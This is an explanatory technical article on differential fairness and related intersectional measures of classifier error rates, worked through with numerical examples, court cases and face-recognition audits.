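# Differential fairness and intersectional fairness measures for classifier error rates

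## Error rates and intersecting groups

Differential fairness and intersectional fairness measures are statistics that summarize how unequally a classifier treats people who differ in several protected attributes at once. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as tax returns into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which an auditor wants to check for unfair treatment. An intersectional group consists of the people who have the same value for every attribute considered, such as Black women over 45.

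Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed subgroup fairness, which weights each group's deviation from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed differential fairness, which is based on the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities of an outcome. Each measure gives one number per classifier, which makes classifiers easy to rank, but different measures can rank the same classifiers differently. Explaining these differences requires the underlying error rates.

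### The confusion matrix

Suppose a benefits office runs a classifier over 1,000 claims to look for fraud. A positive label means "suspected fraud". In truth 100 of the claims are fraudulent and 900 are honest, and the classifier flags 70 of the fraudulent claims and 90 of the honest ones. Statisticians lay such counts out in a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
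| Fraudulent | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

Dividing each cell by its row total gives four rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive, here 70 of 100, or 70 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it marks negative, 30 per cent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive, here 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. Specificity is one minus the FPR, 90 per cent. Below, "negatives" means everyone in the bottom row, flagged or not.

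The FPR is the probability that an honest claim is flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged claims that are honest, which here is 90 of 160, or 56 per cent. Investigators can use that share to judge how far to trust a flag. Where a flag leads to an investigation or a frozen payment, the FPR is the risk that an honest claimant would want spread fairly.

Three criteria use these rates to test fairness between groups. Parity of outcomes, also known as demographic or statistical parity, requires the classifier to give the positive label to the same share of every group. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group, and equalized odds also requires the same FPR.

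Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they found parity of outcomes inadequate. Parity of outcomes lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. They had a beneficial positive label in mind, such as a loan, so equal opportunity protects the people who deserve that label. When the label is harmful, the people who deserve protection are the negatives, and the corresponding requirement is equal FPRs. Kearns and colleagues use the name "equal opportunity" for equal FPRs, which can confuse readers of both papers.

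All three criteria depend only on the person's group, the true outcome and the classifier's label, so an outsider can check them without seeing the model. But two classifiers with identical counts get identical results, even if they work differently inside.

### What a check on one attribute can miss

The usual audit compares women with men, then Black people with white people, and stops. Take a population with 1,000 negatives in each of four groups and these false-positive rates:

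| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Every marginal rate is 20 per cent, so the classifier passes the separate checks for gender and race with no gap. Yet it is three times as likely to flag an honest Black woman as an honest white woman.

Separate rates for women, men, white people and Black people can hide differences between the groups where these categories intersect. When the four intersecting groups are of equal size, the separate rates give only three independent constraints on the four groups' rates, so one quantity stays free. For example, if the rates are 20 + *d* per cent for Black women and white men, and 20 − *d* per cent for Black men and white women, then any *d* from 0 to 20 gives a rate of 20 per cent for women, men, white people and Black people alike. At *d* = 0 all four groups face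 the same risk, while at *d* = 20 the classifier flags 40 per cent of Black women and white men and nobody in the other two groups.

Kearns and colleagues give an extreme example, a classifier that gives a positive label to all Black men and white women and to no one else. Half of the people in each racial group and half of each gender then get the positive label, even though no Black women or white men do. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party.

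Exact cancellation of this kind is a constructed case, but partial cancellation is enough to mislead. The rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. The highest single-attribute rate can therefore understate the risk of the worst-off intersectional group but never overstate it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data, so the problem can arise without deliberate design. Debiasing methods, which change data, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups, do not reliably help if they work on one attribute at a time. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes later experiments in which common methods often satisfied the single-attribute constraints but left substantial violations for intersectional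 groups. This is expected, because constraining the single-attribute rates does not limit *d* beyond the range of possible rates.

### From the courts to commercial software

Legal scholars described this problem before computer scientists did. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, although Foulds and colleagues note that the ideas are much older. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) criticized what she called the single-axis framework of American antidiscrimination law, and one of its main examples resembles the table above.

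In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the women join another race discrimination suit against the company. It refused to let them combine the two claims, because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

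A second case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, shows the difficulty of relying on data about the combined group. The courts would not let a Black woman represent all women at the firm or use the overall figures on sex or race, so she had only the statistics on Black women. They had held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts, but the court observed that promoting two more would have produced the expected number, and it declined to infer discrimination from such a small difference. Intersectional measures have the same difficulty, because small groups provide weak evidence.

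Crenshaw held that the experience of Black women is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, and that the whole framework needed rethinking, not just a finer breakdown by group. A statistic computed from the cells of a table captures only part of that argument. In the 10/30/30/10 table, for instance, the 30 per cent for white men counts exactly the same as the 30 per cent for Black women.

An early measured case in machine learning came almost thirty years later, when Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and skin type, with a dermatologist making the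 final decision on skin type, and ran them through the systems in April and May 2017. The error rates below are the percentages of each group's faces that a system assigned to the wrong gender.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
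| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For Face++, skin type made almost no difference to the error rate among men (0.7 against 0.8 per cent), but among women the rate was almost six times as high for darker-skinned faces. The 16.5 per cent error rate for darker-skinned people is therefore not typical of either men or women, since it averages a rate below 1 per cent for men with a rate of about one in three for women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the faces but accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors in each of the three systems.

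This is milder than strict gerrymandering, because women did worse than men and darker faces worse than lighter ones in all three systems, so a single-attribute audit would have found disparities. But it would have put IBM's worst error rate at 22.4 per cent when it was 34.7. The paper's rows headed TPR and FPR do not follow the usual definitions. Microsoft's system labelled 89.3 per cent of the women correctly, which is the ordinary TPR if "female" counts as positive, but the paper reports this figure as the positive predictive value.

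British police use face-recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs, running around 25,000 searches a month according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,914 test searches using photographs of people who had no picture in a reference set of about 180,000, so every match was a false positive. At one match threshold, 5.5 per cent of searches with a Black person's photograph returned a false match, against 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. A single gender effect does not fit both the Black and Asian results, since the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, but 3.0 per cent for Asian women and 5.3 per cent for Asian men, though the difference among Asian people was not statistically significant.

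These rates are calculated per search, but the people a false match puts at risk are those whose custody photographs come up. They usually, but not always, belong to the same group as the person in the search image. At a stricter threshold, false matches fell to zero for every group, while the share of correct matches fell from 99.0 to 91.9 per cent. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after an earlier warning in 2024, then reversed the decision the following month when forces complained of too few leads. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm.

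### How many groups there are

The judge's worry about permutation and combination was at least arithmetically sound, because the number of intersectional groups is the product of the number of values each attribute takes. Two genders, five ethnic categories, three age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 60 groups. In general, *d* two-valued attributes make 2ᵈ groups, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups and eighteen give 262,144. If an auditor also wants coarser groups, such as women of any race, each two-valued attribute gains a third option, "any", and ten attributes give 59,048 groups, not counting the whole population.

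Dividing a population into more intersecting groups leaves less data for each. Ten thousand negatives spread over 60 groups average about 167 per group, and in real populations some groups have fewer. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list this sparsity among the main difficulties of the field, along with deciding how fine the groups should be. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies if they count as a group, so the choice of groups has to be limited. They fix in advance a family of groups defined by protected attributes, and the measures in the following sections all do this in some form.

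### Three classifiers

An invented example helps compare the measures. It has three classifiers, A, B and C, and four intersectional groups with 5,000, 3,000, 1,500 and 500 negatives, 10,000 in all. The positive label is harmful, like the fraud flag above, so a lower FPR is better for the people classified. The comparison ignores how much real fraud each classifier catches.

| | Negatives | A | B | C |
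|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5,000 | 8% | 18% | 4% |
| Group 2 | 3,000 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| Group 3 | 1,500 | 14% | 19% | 8% |
| Group 4 | 500 | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Overall FPR | 10,000 | 10.1% | 18.35% | 5.6% |

The overall rates weight each group by its size. A wrongly flags 400 + 300 + 210 + 100 = 1,010 people, which is 10.1 per cent of 10,000. B wrongly flags 1,835 people and C wrongly flags 560.

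Group 4 is the smallest and has the highest error rate under A, B and C. Under B, the other groups do nearly as badly, with all four rates within four percentage points of each other. Under C, group 4's rate is 4.5 times group 1's, but every group has a lower rate than under A or B. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates is smaller under A, at 2.5.

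## The original definition of differential fairness

After the 2018 preprint, Foulds and colleagues presented a short version of their definition at ICDE, a database conference, in 2020. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023), a journal article, gives the fullest account and includes a long list of caveats. The formula is the same in all three.

### Five criteria for an intersectional measure

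Before proposing a formula, Foulds and colleagues decided what an intersectional measure should do, based on a view of why groups differ. Many fairness measures treat differences in "merit" or "risk" between groups as facts that a fair system may act on, a principle known as inframarginality. According to intersectionality theory, much of the difference comes from racism, poverty and other disadvantages that compound one another.

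Their example is a college that selects students by predicted grades. Chronic stress, poor health care and bullying pull down the past grades of some groups, so a model that predicts grades accurately will carry those disadvantages into its admissions decisions. If underlying potential is about equal across groups, they argue, a fair process should usually produce similar outcomes for all of them. From this they arrive at five criteria:

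- A. The definition considers several protected attributes.
- B. It protects every intersection of their values, such as Black women.
- C. It still protects the values of each single attribute, such as women.
- D. It protects minority groups, which often suffer most from discrimination.
- E. It works to correct systematic differences between groups, on the assumption that structural oppression caused them, and does not codify them.

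Criterion E is the contentious one, since anyone who accepts the inframarginal view will deny that such differences always need correcting. The five criteria also do not single out one formula. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that subgroup fairness, which fails D because it weights each group by its size, could meet that criterion if it dropped the weight. They chose a ratio of probabilities instead, mainly because ratios were already used in American employment law and in the mathematics of privacy.

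### The bound on ratios

Call any process that turns a person's data x into an outcome y a mechanism, M. It can be a classifier, a lottery or an admissions office. Let s stand for one combination of values of all the protected attributes, that is, one intersectional group. The mechanism is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups sᵢ and sⱼ that occur in the population,

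e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(x) = y | sᵢ) / P(M(x) = y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If ε is 0, all groups have the same probability of each outcome. If ε is 0.69, one group can be up to about twice as likely as another to get a given outcome.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and the condition becomes |ln P(y | sᵢ) − ln P(y | sⱼ)| ≤ ε. For a given outcome, the largest such difference is always between the group with the highest probability and the group with the lowest. The smallest ε that satisfies the definition is therefore

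ε = the largest value, over all outcomes y, of [ln max P(y | s) − ln min P(y | s)]

where the maximum and minimum run over the groups. This form saves work. Sixty groups make 1,770 pairs, but the auditor needs only the two extreme groups for each outcome. Any number above the smallest ε also satisfies the bound, so authors who report "the" ε of a classifier mean the smallest one.

The full definition also includes a set Θ of probability distributions that could plausibly have generated the data, and the bound must hold under each of them. Θ matters for the link to privacy, but Foulds and colleagues typically assume a single distribution in practice, and the formulas here also use one.

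If one group never receives an outcome that another group sometimes receives, one probability in the ratio is zero and ε is infinite. Kearns and colleagues' gerrymandered classifier therefore has infinite ε. So does a less extreme classifier that happens never to give one tiny group an outcome that others receive, which is one reason estimating ε from small samples needs care.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the bound with an employer who hires everyone scoring at least 10.5 on a test. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10 in group 1 and 12 in group 2, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The employer hires 30.9 per cent of group 1 and 93.3 per cent of group 2, a ratio of about 3. It rejects 69.1 per cent of group 1 and 6.7 per cent of group 2, a ratio of 10.35. ε is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, ln 10.35 = 2.337.

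When there are only two outcomes, the one with the larger ratio between groups determines ε. Let p be the highest and q the lowest probability of the positive outcome in any group. The ratio for the positive outcome is p/q, and the ratio for the negative outcome is (1 − q)/(1 − p). The positive ratio is larger exactly when p(1 − p) > q(1 − q), which, since p is greater than q, holds exactly when p + q < 1. So ε is determined by whichever outcome is rarer on average across these two groups. For a fraud classifier that flags few people, ε comes from the ratio of flag rates, and for an employer who hires most applicants, it comes from the ratio of rejection rates.

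### The 80 per cent rule

American regulators used a bound on ratios long before machine learning researchers did. Guidelines on employee selection from 1978 contain the four-fifths rule, or 80 per cent rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies compare the selection rates of different races, sexes and ethnic groups, and they generally treat a rate below 80 per cent of the highest one as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. If an employer hires 50 per cent of men who apply and 35 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.7, which the agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

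The 80 per cent rule's ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8 = 0.2231. Differential fairness extends the rule to intersections of attributes and replaces the single cut-off with a sliding scale. It also covers every outcome, whereas the rule covers only the favourable one, so it is much stricter in some settings. If ε is 0.2231 or less, every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of every other's, but an employer can pass the rule with a larger ε. For example, if an employer rejects 1 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, the selection rates are 99 and 98 per cent and the employer easily passes the rule, but the rejection rates make ε equal to ln 2, or 0.69.

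The rule's legal standing weakened in 2026. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations after a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, also drafted a proposal to rescind them and sent it to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The value 0.2231 is still a familiar reference point, but federal policy is now a weaker reason to choose it than when Foulds and colleagues wrote.

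### The admissions example

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with admissions to an imaginary University X. They adapted the numbers from a comparison of kidney stone treatments that statistics teachers often use. Each cell gives the number of applicants admitted and the number who applied.

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
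| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

The table is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when an analyst merges groups. Within each race, the university admits gender A at a higher rate. Overall, it admits gender B at a higher rate, because most applicants of gender B belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rate, and most applicants of gender A belong to race 2.

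For gender and race together, ε is the larger of two log-ratios, one for admission and one for rejection, each comparing the highest and lowest rates among the four inner cells. The highest and lowest admission rates are 81/87 = 0.931 and 55/80 = 0.6875, which give a ratio of 1.354 and a log-ratio of 0.303. The university rejects 6 of 87 applicants of gender A and race 1 (6.9 per cent) and 25 of 80 applicants of gender B and race 2 (31.3 per cent), which gives a ratio of 4.53 and a log-ratio of 1.511. The published ε of 1.511 is therefore the log-ratio for rejection. The two groups differ by 24.4 percentage points on either outcome, but that difference is much larger relative to a rejection rate of 6.9 per cent than to an admission rate of 68.8 per cent.

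The same calculation on the table's margins gives the other two values Foulds and colleagues report, 0.2329 for gender and 0.8667 for race.

| Attributes | Lowest admission rate ÷ highest | Log-ratio, admission | Log-ratio, rejection (= ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.945 | 0.057 | 0.233 |
| Race | 0.816 | 0.203 | 0.867 |
| Gender and race | 0.738 | 0.303 | 1.511 |

The second column applies the 80 per cent rule. University X would pass an audit that checked gender and race separately, though only narrowly for race. It would fail a comparison of the four intersectional groups, where the ratio falls below 0.8.

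Not all later papers count both outcomes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) restates the definition with a general outcome y, as Foulds and colleagues do. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* restates it for the positive outcome alone, which on this table gives 0.303 instead of 1.511. It also writes the bound as ln(1 + ε) where the original has ε, so a log-ratio of 0.303 would correspond to an ε of 0.354. The same 700 applicants could thus give an ε of 1.511, 0.303 or 0.354, and anyone comparing values of ε between papers needs to check which formula each paper used.

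Counting only the favourable outcome keeps the measure close to the 80 per cent rule, but it makes the result depend on which outcome the analyst labels as positive. It also hides that University X turns away one group at more than four times the rate of another. Foulds and colleagues' reading of ε as a privacy guarantee requires counting both outcomes.

### Why the intersections cover every subset

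For gender and race together, ε is 1.511, which is higher than for either attribute alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that a mechanism that is ε-differentially fair over a set of attributes is also ε-differentially fair over any subset of them, so ε for the full set is never lower than for a subset. For example, an ε calculated over gender, race and nationality also limits the inequality between women and men, between nationalities, and between combinations of gender and nationality. The measure meets criterion C because of this property.

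The proof rests on a fact about averages, which the admissions table shows in numbers. Of the 350 applicants of gender A, 87 belong to race 1 and 263 to race 2. Their overall rejection rate is

(87/350) × 6.9% + (263/350) × 27.0% = 22.0%

which has to lie between 6.9 and 27.0 per cent, because the two weights are positive and add up to one. The general argument has four steps.

1. Fix an outcome y. Let H be the highest probability of y in any full intersectional group and L the lowest.
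2. Take a coarser group d, such as women, and let r run over the combinations of the attributes left out, such as race. The law of total probability gives P(y | d) = Σ P(r | d) × P(y | d, r), a weighted average of probabilities for full intersectional groups.
3. Each of those probabilities is at most H and at least L, so the average is too. This holds for every coarser group, including the one with the highest rate and the one with the lowest.
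4. Hence ln max P(y | d) − ln min P(y | d) ≤ ln H − ln L ≤ ε. The same reasoning applies to every outcome, so ε over the full intersections bounds ε over the subset.

In the example, H for rejection is 31.3 per cent and L is 6.9 per cent. The rates for gender A (22.0 per cent) and gender B (17.4 per cent) fall between them, as do the rates for the two races. Simpson's paradox can reverse the order of the genders, but both of their rates must stay between L and H.

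Step 3 does not depend on the coarser group being formed by dropping an attribute, so the bound also holds for any group assembled from the cells, such as everyone except white men. With ten two-valued attributes, checking the 1,024 full intersections is enough to bound all 59,048 groups defined by one or more of the attributes. Subgroup fairness lacks this property because it weights each group by its share of the population, and coarser groups have larger shares. Its auditors therefore have to specify the coarser groups as well.

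The theorem does not work in reverse, since small values of ε for gender and for race do not limit ε for the two together. If a classifier flagged each group at the rates in the earlier 10/30/30/10 table, ε would be 0 for gender, 0 for race and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the intersections. The theorem also does not cover groups finer than those used to calculate ε, so an ε over gender and race gives no assurance about disabled Black women.

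ε can therefore only stay level or rise as an auditor adds attributes, and the rise can be steep. Foulds and colleagues measured it on two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants assessed by a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and sentencing, and Adult contains incomes from the 1994 US census. On COMPAS, ε was 0.10 for race, 0.93 for gender and 1.32 for both. On Adult, it was 1.03 for gender, 1.75 for gender and race, and 1.98 for gender, race and nationality. Because auditing more attributes usually gives a higher ε, two values are comparable only if they cover the same attributes.

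The proof holds for rates computed directly from the counts in a table. It can fail for estimators that add pseudo-counts to small groups, because these pull the rates of small cells towards the middle more strongly than the rates of the larger groups that contain them.

### What ε limits: inference and utility

The exponential in the definition comes from differential privacy, a guarantee for algorithms that compute results from personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one record, the probabilities of any result differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, people can contribute their records knowing that this will hardly change what happens to them.

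Differential fairness compares two groups of people, where differential privacy compares two databases. A differentially private algorithm has to add random noise because the two databases are fixed. Differential fairness also counts the variation among the people in a group, so a deterministic rule such as the hiring threshold of 10.5 can have a finite ε.

Differential fairness is a special case of pufferfish privacy, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's generalization of differential privacy. The designer of a pufferfish guarantee chooses which secrets to protect and which prior beliefs an adversary might hold. If the secrets are the protected attributes and the set of possible beliefs is Θ, the pufferfish bound becomes the fairness bound.

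Foulds and colleagues had a particular adversary in mind, the vendor, meaning whoever uses the classifier's output. People's data stay on a secure server and the vendor sees only the outcomes. A vendor who resents a correction for bias might retaliate against the groups that benefited, and could do so more easily if an outcome gave away a person's group. By Bayes' rule,

P(sᵢ | y) / P(sⱼ | y) = [P(y | sᵢ) / P(y | sⱼ)] × [P(sᵢ) / P(sⱼ)]

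The first factor on the right is the ratio that ε bounds, so learning the outcome can change the odds between any two groups by a factor of at most e^ε.

At University X, 80 applicants are of gender B and race 2 and 87 are of gender A and race 1, so before any decision the odds between these groups are 80 to 87, or 0.92. Among rejected applicants the odds are 25 to 6, or 4.17, an increase by a factor of 4.53, or e^1.511. Among admitted applicants the odds fall only to 55 to 81, or 0.68. An adversary therefore learns much more about an applicant's group from a rejection than from an admission, and an ε calculated from admissions alone would miss this. The guarantee assumes that the adversary's prior beliefs belong to Θ, which nobody can verify, and Foulds and colleagues describe it as protection against a "reasonable adversary".

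In economic terms, the definition limits the ratio between groups' expected utilities. Suppose each outcome y has a value u(y) ≥ 0 for the person who receives it. The expected utility of group s is the sum of u(y) × P(y | s) over the outcomes. Since each probability for one group is at most e^ε times the same probability for a second, the first group's expected utility is also at most e^ε times the second's. If a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, an approval process with ε = ln 3 could give white men up to three times the expected utility of white women.

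The bound holds for every non-negative utility function, so it may be loose for a particular one. If admission to University X is worth 1 and rejection 0, the best-treated group has 1.354 times the expected utility of the worst-treated, far below the limit of 4.53. If one measures harm instead, counting rejection as 1 and admission as 0, the ratio equals the limit. The ratio also depends on where the zero is set. If admission is worth 11 and rejection 10, the difference in expected utility between the same two groups shrinks to about 2 per cent. An auditor who wants to interpret e^ε in terms of welfare has to decide what each outcome is worth, including where to set the zero.

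Both readings also assume that the mechanism's output is the final decision. Islam and colleagues give the case of a judge who decides on bail after seeing both a risk score and the defendant's file. The file contains data that the vendor was not supposed to see, and the judge may depart from the score, so a low ε for the score does not guarantee a low ε for the bail decisions. Auditors can still measure ε for the judge and the score together from the record of decisions, but they cannot reduce it with Islam and colleagues' training method, because that method adjusts the parameters of a neural network.

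### Bias amplification

A classifier with a high ε may have learned the inequality from its data or added some of its own. To separate the two, Foulds and colleagues calculate ε for the labels in the dataset, treating whatever process produced them as the mechanism, and subtract it from the ε of the classifier:

bias amplification = ε₂ (classifier) − ε₁ (data)

On the COMPAS data, for example, a neural network they trained without a fairness penalty had an ε of 0.773 across race and gender, calculated from its predicted probabilities. The amplification was 0.233, so the ε of the data was 0.540. Under their economic interpretation, the network could increase the disparity in expected utility by a factor of up to e^0.233, about 1.26.

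The subtraction suits people who hold the inframarginal view. It takes the inequality in the data as given and measures only how much the classifier increases it, so it no longer meets criterion E. Foulds and colleagues call it the more politically conservative measure. They suggest informally treating ε₂ and ε₂ − ε₁ as upper and lower bounds on a system's unfairness when nobody knows how much of the difference in the data comes from oppression.

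Amplification has a weakness as a lower bound because it compares two maxima that may come from different groups. Suppose past decisions favoured 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and a new classifier favours 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Amplification is zero, although the classifier has reversed which group is worse off. Amplification can even be negative when a group does worse under the classifier than in the data, as long as the largest ratio has fallen.

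### The version with confounders

Sometimes a difference between groups has an explanation that an auditor may want to accept. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher overall rate than women. A study found that women had applied more often to selective departments. Equal overall rates would be the wrong target, because a university could reach them only if some departments treated women and men differently.

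For such cases, Foulds and colleagues define differential fairness with confounders. Let c be a variable, such as the department, that affects the outcome and may differ between groups. The mechanism meets the definition if it is ε-differentially fair within every value of c. For a university, the department with the largest gap determines the overall ε. If the confounder is not recorded, they suggest inferring it with a statistical model.

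They also state a theorem that fairness within every department, at a given ε, implies fairness overall at the same ε, even in the presence of Simpson's paradox. The claim appears in the preprint, the journal article and Foulds and colleagues' conference talk, and it is wrong. Take a university with two departments, one admitting 80 per cent of applicants and the other 20 per cent, with no difference between women and men in either. Let 90 per cent of men apply to the lenient department and 90 per cent of women to the selective one. The overall rates are then

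- men: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- women: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

Within each department ε is 0, but overall it is ln(74/26) = 1.05. This is an exaggerated form of the Berkeley pattern, which motivated the definition.

The error is in one line of the proof. The ratio of overall rates is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums over departments. The proof divides each department's term in both sums by the probability of the outcome in that department. This can change the ratio because the probability varies between departments. In the example, the step turns 0.74/0.26 into (0.9 + 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.9), which is 1.

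The theorem does hold if all groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. More generally, if each department's share of one group's applicants is at most e^δ times its share of any other group's, then the overall ε is at most the departmental ε plus δ. In the example, δ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which is well above the actual overall ε of 1.05. The subset theorem is unaffected because it compares averages with the extremes across all cells rather than within one department.

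An auditor who finds equal treatment in every department therefore has to look at the overall rates separately and decide whether the sorting into departments is acceptable. Islam and colleagues report that gender discrimination varies between fields and is a major factor in which subjects women choose. Conditioning on department removes from the measure any unfairness that affected that choice.

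The definition leaves the choice of c open. If c is the true outcome, the bound applies separately to people who are truly negative and people who are truly positive, so it limits the ratios between groups of false-positive rates and of true-positive rates. Foulds and colleagues call this extension straightforward and leave it to future work.

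## Differential fairness applied to false-positive rates

The original definition compares how often each group receives an outcome, whether or not its members deserved it. An auditor of a fraud classifier usually wants to compare only how often it flags honest claimants in each group. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) worked out this version of the definition in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*.

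### Conditioning on the true label

They kept the bound on ratios and changed the probability inside it. Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the classifier's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Parity of outcomes uses P(Ŷ = 1 | s), the share of group s that the classifier marks positive. The error-rate versions add a condition on Y:

- TPR parity: e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, sᵢ) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, sⱼ) ≤ e^ε for every pair of groups.
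- FPR parity: the same bound with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1.
- Equalized odds: both bounds hold for the same ε.

The ε for equalized odds is the larger of the ε for true-positive rates (TPRs) and the ε for false-positive rates (FPRs). If the largest ratio between groups' TPRs is 1.2 and the largest ratio between their FPRs is 3, the ε for equalized odds is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The subset theorem, by which ε over the full intersections limits ε for any smaller set of attributes, still holds. Conditioning on Y = 0 leaves only the true negatives, among whom the FPR is the rate of positive predictions. The original proof therefore applies, with each cell weighted by its share of the coarser group's negatives. Suppose groups 1 and 2 of the running example are men and groups 3 and 4 are women. Classifier A flags 700 of 8,000 honest men (8.75 per cent) and 310 of 2,000 honest women (15.5 per cent).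 The log-ratio is 0.572, below the 0.916 between groups 1 and 4.

A drawback of conditioning on the recorded label is that it treats the label as the truth. Foulds and colleagues had set error-rate measures aside for a related reason. Such measures concern the reliability of predictions, not who gets what, so they do not directly serve the criterion that a measure should help correct structural inequality. As an example of a compromised label, Islam and colleagues cite the COMPAS data, which count a defendant as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years. This conflates arrests with crimes and builds any bias in policing into the label. An FPR calculated on these data leaves out people whom the police wrongly arrested, because the data record them as positives.

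### Two ratios for one error rate

Morina and colleagues bound the ratio for the positive label only, whereas the original definition covers every outcome. A true negative can receive two labels, though. The classifier may flag an honest claimant, with a probability equal to the FPR, or clear the claimant, with a probability equal to the specificity. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, used the second probability. They define differential fairness for any performance measure m, on the convention that a higher m means better performance, and for false positives they set m to 1 − FPR. The two formulas are

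FPR version: ε = ln(highest FPR) − ln(lowest FPR)

specificity version: ε = ln(1 − lowest FPR) − ln(1 − highest FPR)

Both measures are called "differential fairness" for false-positive rates, but their values can differ widely. The table applies them to the three running examples and to two more classifiers, D and E, which each have only two groups.

| | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | ε, FPR version | ε, specificity version |
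|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 20% | 0.916 | 0.140 |
| B | 18% | 22% | 0.201 | 0.050 |
| C | 4% | 18% | 1.504 | 0.158 |
| D | 1% | 4% | 1.386 | 0.031 |
| E | 20% | 40% | 0.693 | 0.288 |

The FPR and specificity versions rank classifiers A, B and C in the same order, with B the fairest and C the least fair, but they rank D and E in opposite orders. Among 1,000 honest people in each group, D flags 10 in one group and 40 in the other, while E flags 200 and 400. Under the FPR version, D is twice as unfair as E, because 40 is four times 10 and 400 is twice 200. Under the specificity version, E is more than nine times as unfair as D.

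The two versions disagree because they divide the same gap, the highest FPR minus the lowest, by different averages. The FPR version divides by the logarithmic mean of the two FPRs, and the specificity version divides by the logarithmic mean of the two specificities. For A, the gap is 0.12 and the divisors are 0.131 and 0.859. When false positives are rare, the specificities are close to 1, so the specificity version is only slightly larger than the gap. The FPR version divides by a small number, and it grows without limit as the lowest FPR approaches zero.

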